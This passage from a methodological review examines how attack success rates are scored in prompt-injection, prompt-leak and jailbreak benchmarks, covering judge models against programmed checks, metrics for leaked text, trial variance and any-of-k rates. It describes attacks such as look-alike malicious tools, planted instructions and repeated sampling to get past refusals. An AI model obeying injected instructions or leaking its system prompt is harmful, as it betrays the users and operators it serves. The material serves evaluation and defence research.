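They also compared the two methods on six of the attack types, using four models and one run of each variant. The average ASR was 76.7% with programmed checks (92 successes in 120 runs) and 83.3% with a judge model (100 in 120). The gap on one attack type, in which a malicious tool has a name very similar to a legitimate tool's, is as large as the whole difference. The programmed check recorded 12 successes in 20 runs of this attack, and the judge recorded 20 in 20. On the other five types, the judge's ASR was sometimes higher and sometimes lower,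 and the differences cancel out. Some of them could be due to chance, since the two methods seem to have scored separate runs of the same scenarios.

Birhan and colleagues explain that the programmed check covers only whether the model called the look-alike tool, while the judge's verdict also depends on whether the model trusted the tool's output. But all four models scored exactly 60% on the programmed check, as did eight of the nine models in the main benchmark on this attack. This would happen if three of the five variants always passed the check and the other two never did. If so, the figure probably reflects how the variants or their checks were written more than any difference in how models behave.

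Both methods in COPEX sometimes ignore the later stages. In a trace printed in the paper, the program counted the look-alike attack as a success although both of the model's calls to the malicious tool returned exit code 256. A nonzero exit code normally means that a command failed. Under the judge's instructions, an unintended call can count as a success even if the agent then warns the user about the injection. This rule is reasonable for measuring whether someone can manipulate a model, but it doesn't account for whether the user would find out in time to act.

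### Matching leaked text

If the attacker wants text, such as a system prompt or a user's conversation, a program can compare the output with the secret in several ways, which give different results even on very short texts. Suppose a shop's assistant has the secret instruction "The refund limit is 50 dollars", and four attacks produce the outputs below. The comparison ignores capitalization and punctuation.

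| Output | Exact match | Substring match | Edit score | Word precision / recall | Reveals the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure, my rule says the refund limit is 50 dollars | No | Yes | 0.60 | 60% / 100% | Yes |
| The refund limit is 90 dollars | No | No | 0.83 | 83% / 83% | No |
| Customers can get back at most fifty | No | No | 0 | 0% / 0% | Yes |
| Dollars 50 is limit refund the | No | No | 0 | 100% / 100% | Yes |

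An exact match requires the whole output to equal the secret, so it misses a leak that begins with a polite opening. A substring match requires the secret to appear somewhere in the output. This works very well for a password or a random code, which the model is unlikely to produce by accident and cannot paraphrase, but less well for ordinary sentences, as the third output shows.

The edit score is based on the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. *ContextLeak* uses this version, where A is the text the attacker received, C is the secret, and the lengths are in tokens:

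$$\text{edit score} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Lev}(A, C)}{\max(|A|, |C|)}$$

If each word counts as one token, the first output has 10 tokens and needs 4 deletions, so it scores 1 − 4/10 = 0.60. The second has 6 tokens and needs one substitution, so it scores 0.83. That is the highest edit score of the four, and with a pass mark of 0.7 the second output would be the only success. Yet it is also the only one that leaks nothing of value, because the wrong word is the number.

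Word overlap ignores word order, so it scores the reversed sentence at 100%, and the attacker can easily put that sentence back in order. It also scores the false sentence at 83%.

Embedding similarity is an attempt to compare meanings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

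$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Here u and v are the vectors of the output and the secret. This is the only one of the five methods likely to give the paraphrase any credit. It would probably score the sentence with the wrong number even higher, since that sentence uses nearly the same words as the secret.

*ContextLeak* shows that embedding similarity can be high even when edit similarity is low. When attacks tried to steal the user's prompt, one comparison method averaged 0.77 on embedding similarity but only 0.20 on edit similarity. A reader who saw only the 0.77 might think the attacker had recovered most of the prompt. Across all ten methods in the table, embedding similarity ranged from 0.73 to 1.00 and edit similarity from 0.17 to 0.99. The researchers used edit similarity to train their attack because it is stricter about exact recovery.

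These scores cover only the cases in which the agent selected the malicious tool, much like the precision figures in *Imprompter*. One simple attack had an edit score of 0.84 but got its tool selected for only 14% of users. If the other users are counted as zero, its score falls to 0.12, compared with 0.91 for the study's own attack.

*ContextLeak* reports precision and recall for stolen lists of tools. Its program searches the output for every tool name in two public collections and compares the names it finds with the user's real list. The program does not detect invented names that are in neither collection, so they do not lower precision. *Imprompter*'s word precision counts invented words as errors, so the two kinds of precision are not comparable.

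### Where programmed checks go wrong

Bhagwatkar and colleagues looked for faults in AgentDojo and other benchmarks while testing a defence of their own. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to send a colleague a summary of an article. The check was too strict because it required the colleague's inbox to gain exactly one message, so an agent that sent the right summary and then a second message failed.

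They also found tasks that were impossible to complete. For example, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the planted instructions have replaced the amount and account number in the file, so the agent loses the utility point whether or not it obeys the attacker. After the researchers corrected faults like these, GPT-4o's utility under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%.

A harmless action can also satisfy a check. Agent Security Bench, a set of 400 tests, counts an attack as successful whenever the agent calls one of the attacker's tools, even though several of these tools do nothing harmful. The benchmark also adds the attacker's tools to the agent's shortlist for each step, even if the agent did not choose them. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let GPT-4o choose freely from the full set of tools, the ASR fell to 9.25%. They give the original figure as 73.58%, but their appendix lists that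 number for GPT-4o with a defence switched on and 67.50% without one.

A check can also make the opposite error and miss harm that its designer did not foresee. Zhang and colleagues note that AgentDojo's strict rule counts a transfer to the wrong account as a failed attack. The attacker gets nothing, but the user still loses the money. The passport number read out in a reply is another example. Similarly, a check for a leaked password would miss one that the model spelled out with spaces between the letters.

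Still, a programmed check makes the same mistake every time, and anyone can read the code to find it. Bhagwatkar and colleagues could identify the rule about exactly one message, replace it and publish the corrected benchmark. An evaluator who has saved the final states can easily rescore old runs with a better check, although a fault in the tasks themselves, such as the missing bill, requires new runs. Errors by judge models are harder to trace. When Birhan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rescore the trials that Claude Haiku 4.5 had judged, the two models agreed on 84.2% of them, and there was no code to inspect for the source of the disagreements.

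Repeatable errors do not necessarily cancel out in comparisons between models. On the original Agent Security Bench, undefended GPT-4o looked slightly more vulnerable than Llama 3.3 70B, with an ASR of 67.5% against 62.6%. After the correction, GPT-4o's ASR fell to 9.25%, while Llama's fell only to 52.9%.

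## Averaging over repeated trials

Even with a programmed check, the verdict can change from run to run because the model's output changes. Evaluators therefore often run each goal several times and average the verdicts, as Fu and colleagues did with three trials per conversation in *Imprompter*. The average estimates the per-attempt success rate (ASR@1), the average chance that a single attempt succeeds. If an attack works in two of three trials on one goal and in none of three on another, the estimate is 33%.

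Extra trials don't systematically raise or lower this estimate. They make it less noisy, though often by less than one would expect.

### The variance of the average

Suppose an evaluator picks n goals at random from a much larger population and runs m trials on each. Each goal has its own success chance p. The average of m trials on one goal has an expected value of p and a variance of p(1−p)/m. The value of p also differs from goal to goal. The law of total variance adds these two sources of variation, so the variance of one goal's average is Var(p) + E[p(1−p)]/m, where E means the average over the population of goals. Averaging over n independent goals divides this by n:

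$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{estimated ASR}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{n} + \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{nm}$$

The first term reflects luck in which goals the evaluator picked, and the second reflects luck in how the runs came out. Only the second contains m. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied this split to language model tests in general.

Suppose an evaluation samples 100 conversations from a population in which the attack's chance of success, p, averages 0.85. If p is 0.95 for half of the population and 0.75 for the other half, then Var(p) is 0.1², or 0.01, and E[p(1−p)] is (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.25)/2, or 0.1175. With three trials per conversation, the variance of the average success rate is 0.01/100 + 0.1175/300, or about 0.00049, so the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. At the other extreme, the attack always works on 85% of conversations and never works on the rest.

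| Standard error, in percentage points | 1 trial | 3 trials | 10 trials | Unlimited trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p is 0.95 or 0.75 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| p is 1 or 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

When every p is 0 or 1, a second run on the same conversation repeats the first result. The look-alike-tool attack in COPEX may come close to this, since it repeatedly scored exactly 60%.

The two rows agree for a single trial because Var(p) and E[p(1−p)] always add up to P(1−P), where P is the mean. One trial per goal is therefore enough to calculate a standard error, but not to tell whether more trials per goal would reduce it. To find that out, the evaluator has to run at least some of the goals twice.

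### More trials or more goals

For a fixed number of runs, one run on each of many goals gives the most precise average. *Imprompter*-style testing with three trials on each of 100 conversations takes 300 runs. Using those runs to test 300 conversations once each would give a standard error of 2.1 points in both rows of the table, compared with 2.2 and 3.6 for the repeated design. *How Low Can You Go* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, reaches the same conclusion about estimating a model's pass rate.

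Repeating questions instead of adding new ones can greatly increase error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) examines MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark where differences between questions account for about 80% of the variance. Using the budget for three runs per question led to roughly 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a planned allocation that added questions first.

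New goals are often more expensive than new runs, however, because someone has to write the goal and its programmed check. If preparing a goal costs as much as c runs, minimising the variance for a fixed total cost gives

$$m = \sqrt{c \cdot \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{\mathrm{Var}(p)}}$$

With c = 10, the best number of trials is about 11 when each goal's p is either 0.95 or 0.75. When every p is 0 or 1, the formula gives zero, which in practice means one trial. If the evaluator has no more goals to add, Miller advises adding trials until E[p(1−p)]/m is much smaller than Var(p). In Miller's example, where success chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second trial cuts the variance by a third, four trials cut it by half, and no number of trials can cut it by more than two thirds.

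Repeated trials help more when comparing attacks. If an evaluator tests two attacks on the same conversations, the first term depends on how much the difference in success chance varies between conversations, which may be very little. Suppose a second attack is exactly five points weaker than the first on every conversation, with p = 0.90 or 0.70. The first term is then zero, and the standard error of the difference falls from 5.2 points with one trial each to 1.6 with ten. The five-point gap is therefore undetectable with one trial each but fairly clear with ten.

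Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models this way and found that variation between runs usually exceeded variation between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant if the evaluator compares single-run averages. Comparing the results problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. The gain could be smaller for attacks than for these tests of ability, because two quite different attacks may work on different goals.

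The evaluator also has to decide whether to treat the goals as a sample from a wider population. NIST's *New Report*, which announced a guide to the statistics of AI testing in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the exact questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). For benchmark accuracy, the first term of the variance disappears. Three trials on the 100 conversations would then give a standard error of 2.0 points when p is 0.95 or 0.75, and a single trial would give the exact answer when p is always 0 or 1. But people who quote an ASR usually want to know about conversations outside the test, so the first term should normally stay.

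Miller advises against lowering the temperature in order to run fewer trials. If a single word decides the outcome, temperature zero rounds each success chance to 0 or 1. For chances spread evenly between 0 and 1, this removes the variation between runs but triples the variance across goals, Var(p), from 1/12 to 1/4. It can also change the average, since an attack with a 40% chance of success on every goal would score 0%.

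### Runs on the same goal are related

A common mistake is to put all 300 runs into the usual formula for independent tests, √(P(1−P)/N). At a mean of 0.85 this gives 2.1 points, which is nearly right when p is 0.95 or 0.75 and far too small when p is 0 or 1. The correlation between two runs on the same goal is

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{P(1-P)}$$

and m runs on one goal are worth m/(1+(m−1)ρ) independent runs. In the milder case ρ is 0.08, so the 300 runs are worth about 259. In the extreme case ρ is 1 and they are worth 100.

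The evaluator can get the right standard error without knowing ρ by averaging the trials for each conversation and dividing the standard deviation of the 100 averages by √100. For more complicated statistics, the evaluator can resample by goal, also called a cluster bootstrap, which doesn't require ρ either. A program draws 100 conversations at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keeps all the trials of each one it draws. It recalculates the ASR, repeats this a thousand times or more, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

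Test cases can also be related to each other. AgentDojo's 949 cases pair user tasks with attacker goals, so many cases share a task or a goal. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how this kind of overlap affects scores, using school mathematics problems that a program generates from templates. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws of problems. With 100 problems from 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and the usual 95% intervals contained the true score about half the time.

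Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%, still short of 95%, because ten templates are too few to show how much templates vary. Qiu proposes estimating the correlation ρ from earlier results and multiplying the width of the usual interval by √(1+(V−1)ρ), where V is the number of problems per template. With ten problems per template and the measured ρ of 0.74, the interval should be about 2.8 times as wide.

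### Wilson intervals and 25 successes in 25 runs

The usual 95% interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails badly near 0% and 100%. T10, the *Imprompter* prompt for personal data, produced a valid tool call in all 25 conversations on LeChat. The estimated standard error is √(1 × 0/25), or zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Resampling by conversation doesn't help, because every resample also contains 25 successes.

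Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend Wilson intervals or Bayesian methods for small tests. The Wilson interval contains every true rate that is reasonably compatible with the observed one, and it calculates the noise from the candidate rate instead of the observed rate. For an observed rate p̂ in N independent runs, with z = 1.96, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N} + \frac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{N}}$$

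For 25 successes in 25 runs, the Wilson interval is 87% to 100%. An attack with a true success rate of 90% would succeed in all 25 runs about 7% of the time. The result is also compatible with an attack that always works on 90% of conversations and never works on the rest, since a random sample of 25 conversations would include none of the resistant ones equally often. If the 25 runs were five trials on each of five conversations, the evidence could be as weak as five independent successes, for which the interval starts at 57%.

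*Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B* (Buskila, 2026) uses both kinds of interval. The study put 250 medical questions to MedGemma, a small medical model, in six wordings with three runs each. Its Wilson intervals for success rates treat every run as independent. One combination of topic and wording had no successes in 150 runs, and the reported upper limit is 2.5%. But those runs covered only 50 questions, and the limit would be 7.1% if runs on the same question always agreed.

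For differences between wordings, Buskila resampled by question, which is the better practice. The most effective wording raised the ASR by 24.0 points, with an interval of 19.1 to 28.9. Even these intervals may be too narrow, because the questions for each topic came from only five templates.

Buskila also reports that the three runs agreed with their majority label 89.8% of the time, and concludes that noise does not dominate the estimates. If that figure is the average share of runs that match the majority, as defined in the methods section, at least one run disagreed in around three in ten combinations of question and wording.

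### How often verdicts change between runs

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured this kind of disagreement on 876 harmful requests from two public collections, with no jailbreak added. Four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labeled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

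A request "flips" if its responses across the five seeds do not all get the same label. Averaged over the four models, 7.8% of requests flipped at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Flip rates for individual models ranged from 4.9% to 12.0% at temperature 0. Some requests flipped because the judge occasionally gave different labels to identical responses.

Flip rates are hard to compare between studies because they rise with the number of runs. A request that gets a different label one time in ten will flip in 41% of sets of five runs and 88% of sets of 20. Flip rates also depend on the labels used. Over all 20 responses, 24.9% of requests flipped, but 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal.

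Larsen then asked how often a single run gives a request the wrong label, treating the majority label of its 20 responses as correct. In the paper's discussion, Larsen reports a rate of 7.6% for Llama 3.1 8B only, with all four temperatures combined. At a fixed temperature, a single run disagreed with the majority label from five runs 1.3% of the time at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends at least three runs per request for 95% agreement with the majority, and ten or more for about 98%. For tests at a fixed temperature, Larsen recommends one run at temperature 0, three at 0.3 and more at higher temperatures.

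This advice is about labeling individual requests correctly. It doesn't apply to an average such as ASR, where a lucky success on one request tends to cancel an unlucky failure on another. Llama 3.1 8B complied fully in 5.9% of its responses, so one run on each of the 876 requests would already give a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points.

Taking a majority vote before averaging can make the ASR less accurate. Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of success on each goal. Averaging single runs gives an expected ASR of 30%. If the evaluator instead takes the majority of three runs on each goal and then averages, the expected ASR is 22%. With five runs it is 16%, and it approaches zero as the number of runs grows.

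### Other models and rare failures

The sample counts may not suit other models, even for labeling. Larsen calculated them only for Llama 3.1 8B, whose flip rate rose from 12.7% at temperature 0.3 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Over the same range, Qwen3 8B's flip rate rose only from 17.6% to 18.4%, so there is little reason to think it needs many more runs at high temperatures. At temperature 0, Llama gave identical text for all five seeds on 73.4% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so on only 17.6%.

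Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, tested GPT-4o and three open-weight models with up to 100 runs per prompt. In a first pass of three runs at temperature 0, 81.7% of prompt-model combinations had no failures (unsafe or otherwise unacceptable responses). With more runs, failures appeared on prompts that had previously shown none, and the estimated failure rates for most prompts settled only after about 20 to 50 runs. Even after 50 runs, the estimate for a prompt that fails half the time has a standard error of 7 percentage points.

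A longer version of the study, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), reports that the average failure rate changed little with temperature for three of the four models. For the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, it fell from about 8% to about 3% as the temperature rose. This doesn't directly contradict Larsen, because an average failure rate doesn't measure disagreement between runs, but it shows that testing at temperature 0 doesn't always produce the lowest failure rate.

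Broadwater concludes that testing with few runs systematically underestimates the risk. This is true of the share of prompts that ever fail, which can only grow with more runs, but three runs give an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate.

Detecting a rare failure on a particular goal takes far more runs than Larsen's three or ten. If an attack works 2% of the time on one goal, three runs will miss it 94% of the time and ten runs 82% of the time. It takes about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. If the same 2% rate applied to all 876 of Larsen's requests, a single pass would produce about 17 or 18 successes, and the average would be reasonably accurate without repetition.

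Many runs are most useful when a single success would be serious or when attackers can retry. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gave a model 50 unaltered harmful requests 100 times each and found by manual inspection that about 42% of the requests succeeded at least once.

### Different patterns behind the same average

An attack with a 50% chance of success on every goal has an ASR of 50%, and so does an attack that always works on half the goals and never on the rest. One trial per goal can't distinguish them. With two trials per goal, the first attack will succeed once and fail once on about half the goals, while the second will never give mixed results. The difference matters to a developer because only the second attack has a distinct group of vulnerable goals, and the developer could look for what they have in common.

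*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the guide that NIST announced, uses a statistical model to separate differences in difficulty between questions from variation in the answers to the same question. NIST gives the example of two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question, but some questions were much harder than others. On questions about whether an argument is logically valid, difficulty varied less and the answers to any one question varied more.

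The average can also hide differences between types of question that can be found without a statistical model. In Buskila's study, MedGemma's overall ASR was 38.0%, but it was 4.7% for questions about skipping emergency care and 83.2% for questions about combining drugs.

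## Counting an attack as successful if any attempt works

An attack that works half the time on every goal has the same average success rate as one that always works on half the goals and never on the rest, but an attacker who can try again would much prefer the first. In ten attempts, it would succeed at least once on 99.9% of goals, while the second would still succeed on only 50%. To measure what a persistent attacker could achieve, an evaluator has to count an attack as successful on a goal if any attempt works, instead of averaging the attempts.

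### Three rates from the same runs

In these made-up results, an evaluator ran one attack four times on each of five goals. A 1 marks a success.

| Goal | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Seven of the 20 runs succeeded, so the per-attempt success rate (ASR@1) is 35%. The attack worked at least once on three of the five goals, so the any-of-4 success rate (ASR@4) is 60%. It worked in all four attempts only on goal A, so the all-of-4 success rate is 20%. A paper could report any of these as "the attack success rate".

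The 35% is the chance that one try works on a random goal, so it is the right figure for an attacker who gets only one. The 60% is the share of goals that an attacker with four tries would achieve. The 20% is the share on which the attack works reliably, which would interest someone who wants to reuse it many times without checking whether it worked.

If each goal has a fixed success chance p and the attempts are independent, the two stricter and looser rates are

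$$\text{any-of-}k = E\left[1-(1-p)^k\right], \qquad \text{all-of-}k = E\left[p^k\right]$$

where E is the average over goals. With more attempts, the any-of-k rate rises towards the share of goals on which the attack has any chance at all, and the all-of-k rate falls towards the share on which it never fails. Neither figure means much unless the evaluator also gives k.

The evaluator can calculate the any-of-k rate for every k up to the number of runs. If s of the M runs on a goal succeeded, the chance that k of those runs, picked at random, include at least one success is

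$$1 - \binom{M-s}{k} \Big/ \binom{M}{k}$$

For two attempts, this gives 1 for goal A, 5/6 for B, 1/2 for C and 0 for the others, an average of 47%. The average for the table rises from 35% with one attempt to 47% with two, 55% with three and 60% with four.

### How much extra attempts add

When CAISI tried each attack 25 times on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average success rate over five planted tasks rose from 57% to 80%, and the rates for individual tasks also changed substantially. Retrying helps only where the outcome is uncertain. If every attack had had a 57% chance on each attempt, practically all of them would have worked within 25 attempts. The rate reached only 80%, so roughly a fifth of the attacks must have had a very low chance or none.

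The increase can be much larger when the starting rate is low. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested Llama 2 7B on 50 harmful requests with no jailbreak added. With one response per request, the ASR was 0% under all three automated evaluators. With 100 responses per request, generated at the default temperature of Ollama, a program for running models locally, the ASR rose to 50% under a judge model, 80% under a trained classifier and 100% under a keyword rule. Some of this increase comes from the evaluators' false positives, which accumulate over attempts, but the researchers still put the rate at about 42% after reading the responses informally.

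The number of attempts can also change which attack scores higher. The same study compared two jailbreaks on Vicuna 7B. DeepInception, which hides the request in layers of fiction, scored 32% with one response per goal. A rewriting attack, which rephrases the request repeatedly, scored 64% with up to 25 responses per goal. When the researchers allowed both attacks up to five responses, DeepInception scored 66% and the rewriting attack scored 16%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

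Two defences can rank differently depending on whether success is counted per attempt or per request. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, made 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, using an attack that disguises the request as a programming exercise. On the model Gemma 2 9B, they compared SAGE, which prompts the model to assess the request for harm before answering, with Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier that screens the request first. SAGE stopped 99.8% of attempts and Llama Guard stopped 95.6%, but the attack succeeded at least once on 12 of the 100 requests with SAGE and on 10 with Llama Guard.

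The 10,000 attempts against SAGE produced 23 successes, which came from 12 different requests. The 444 successes against Llama Guard came from only 10. SAGE looks about 19 times as good if we compare only per-attempt rates, but a gap of two requests is too small to say which defence is better against a persistent attacker.

Another defence, SemanticSmooth, paraphrases the request several times and takes a majority vote on the responses. It cut the per-attempt success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 50% to 33%, but the any-of-100 rate fell only from 95% to 93%.

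Any-of-k rates can be very noisy when successes are rare. In an earlier round of tests against SAGE on Gemma, Zhang and colleagues recorded 22 successes across 15 requests. When they repeated the test with a different random seed on a different computing cluster, they recorded roughly 20 successes across 8 requests. The per-attempt rate barely changed, from 0.22% to 0.20%, but the any-of-100 rate almost halved.

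### The best of 392 responses against one

Comparing an any-of-k rate for one attack with a per-attempt rate for another can mislead readers. Chouldechova and colleagues found such a comparison in a paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported an ASR of 89% for its own method on Llama 2 13B and 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an established attack.

Huang and colleagues' method leaves the request unchanged and varies the sampling settings, such as the temperature. They took eight responses at each of 49 settings, for 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking response, and the judge then decided whether it was a success. GCG runs a 500-step search for a string of characters to append to the request. The model then gave one response per request, with the final string appended.

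With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success. The gap between 89% and 31% is therefore little evidence of which method is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that also counts GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its 500 steps works.

They then tested whether the sampling settings mattered. On the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, they took 49 responses to each of 100 requests at each of the 49 settings. The success rate per attempt stayed around 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests for which at least one of the 49 attempts succeeded rose substantially with temperature.

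A simplified example shows how this can happen. At a low temperature, the attack might always work on 20% of requests and never on the rest, so the per-attempt rate and the any-of-49 rate are both 20%. At a higher temperature, its chance of success might fall to 92% on the first group and rise to 2% on the second. The per-attempt rate is still 20%, but 49 attempts are enough to succeed on 63% of the second group, which raises the any-of-49 rate to 70%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this pattern in their data, where higher temperatures lowered the success chance of many requests and raised that of others from practically zero to slightly above it.

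Counting success this way makes simply repeating a request a strong attack. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, giving each around 50 attempts, but their baseline used only one response to each unmodified request. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 attempts too. On Llama 2 7B, at a temperature of 2.0, its success rate was 83%. In the original comparison, the best jailbreak had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%.

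The 83% overstates how often repetition produces something harmful, because some of Chu and colleagues' requests were harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues also used a different judge, so they do not compare the 83% directly with the 88%. Still, any new jailbreak with a reported any-of-k rate should have to beat k repetitions of the plain request. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a harder baseline, Best-of-N, which randomly changes the request's spelling and capitalization before each attempt.

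Papers often don't make clear which rate they use. In some papers, for example, "Top-1" means the share of goals on which at least one of several attacks works. In others, it means the success rate of the single best attack over all goals. If there are two goals, A and B, and one attack works only on A while another works only on B, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 50%.

### Requiring success every time

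All-of-k rates, which count an attack as successful only if all k attempts work, are much less common. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) argue for one in *The Great Pretender* because published jailbreaks often fail when retried. They describe a prompt that works in 5 of 10 tries, although the method behind it has a published ASR of 80%.

They tested four attacks on five open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two versions of Llama Guard as judges. A jailbreak counted as successful only if all k of the judge's verdicts were "harmful". Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations they tested. For PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting the request until another complies, the ASR fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks did not change.

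The whole drop came from randomness in the judge. When the researchers set the judge's temperature to zero, the rates for one verdict and ten verdicts were identical in every combination. If the target model had written a new response for each verdict, some attacks would surely have failed on a later try, even with a perfectly consistent judge. The ten verdicts therefore appear to be repeated judgments of one saved response, so they measure how consistently the judge labels that response, not whether the attack would work again.

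The all-of-10 rule replaces some false positives with false negatives. A response that the judge marks as harmful 95% of the time is probably harmful, but it gets ten such verdicts in a row only about 60% of the time. Monteuuis and colleagues' conclusion that a single verdict inflates the ASR would be right if every response that gets mixed verdicts were harmless. Without checking the responses by hand, nobody can tell whether the rule makes the ASR more accurate.

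The paper is also inconsistent about the largest effect it reports. The introduction says that raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 inflates the single-verdict ASR by up to 54 points. In the results, the 54 points are a fall in the ten-verdict rate, from 86% to 32%, for the Crescendo attack. The size of the test is also unclear, because one passage mentions an evaluation set of 10 prompts, while the appendix calculates its confidence intervals from 1,000.

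The appendix gives the formula for fresh attempts, the E[pᵏ] above. This rate falls quickly as k grows. An attack with a 90% chance of success per attempt on every goal has an all-of-10 rate of 35%.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Attackers can automate their attempts and make thousands of them, but few evaluators have the resources to do this for every goal. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SABER for predicting the any-of-k rate for a large k from a much smaller test.

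The simplest way to predict the success rate over k attempts is to put each goal's observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and average the results. This can underestimate the rate for goals with no observed successes. If an attack has a 0.5% chance per attempt on some goal, 100 attempts will all fail 61% of the time. The method then predicts that the attack will never work on that goal, even though at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed 99% of the time.

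SABER estimates how the success chances are distributed over all the goals, including chances too small to show up in the test. It assumes a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The density at p is proportional to

$$p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$$

and the mean is α/(α+β). When α is below 1, the density is highest next to zero, so many goals are very hard. The chance that k attempts at one goal all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. Averaging this over the Beta distribution and subtracting it from 1 gives

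$$\mathrm{ASR@}k = 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+k)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+k)} \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions (Γ(4) is 3!, or 6). The approximation on the right is accurate for large k.

In one simulation, Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4. The mean success chance is 0.4/4.4, or about 9%, and Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) is about 1.69. The table compares the resulting rates with those for an attack that has the same 9% chance on every goal.

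| Attempts | Beta distribution, exact | Beta distribution, approximation | Every goal at 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | below zero | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 33% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | 73% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 89% | 100% |

An evaluator who treated all goals as average would expect near-certain success by 100 attempts, but the attack would still have failed on about a quarter of the goals. About 30% of goals in this distribution have a success chance below 1% per attempt, and about 12% have one below 0.1%. These hard goals determine the success rate at large k, where each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of goals not yet achieved by 10^(−0.4), or about 0.4.

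A larger α makes that share shrink faster. Feng and colleagues write in one passage that risk grows rapidly when α is small, but this contradicts their own formula.

To use the method, an evaluator makes n attempts at each goal and finds the values of α and β that make the observed numbers of successes most likely. The version that usually worked best needs only α, because it starts from the measured rate at n attempts:

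$$\mathrm{ASR@}k \approx 1 - (1 - \mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{k}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If an attack succeeds on 70% of goals within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the predicted success rate for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.3 × 0.4, or 88%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two target models and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000, then compared the predictions with measured rates. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. The introduction wrongly gives the average error as 1.25 points, but the abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the twelve rows in the results table.

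The average error is small partly because the true rate at 1,000 attempts was above 97% in six of the twelve combinations, which left little room for error. The average error was 0.8 percentage points in those six and 2.5 in the other six. The largest error was for random changes to the request's text against GPT-4.1 mini, where SABER predicted 82.5% and the measured rate was 88.6%. SABER was still much closer than the simple method, which predicted 67.0%.

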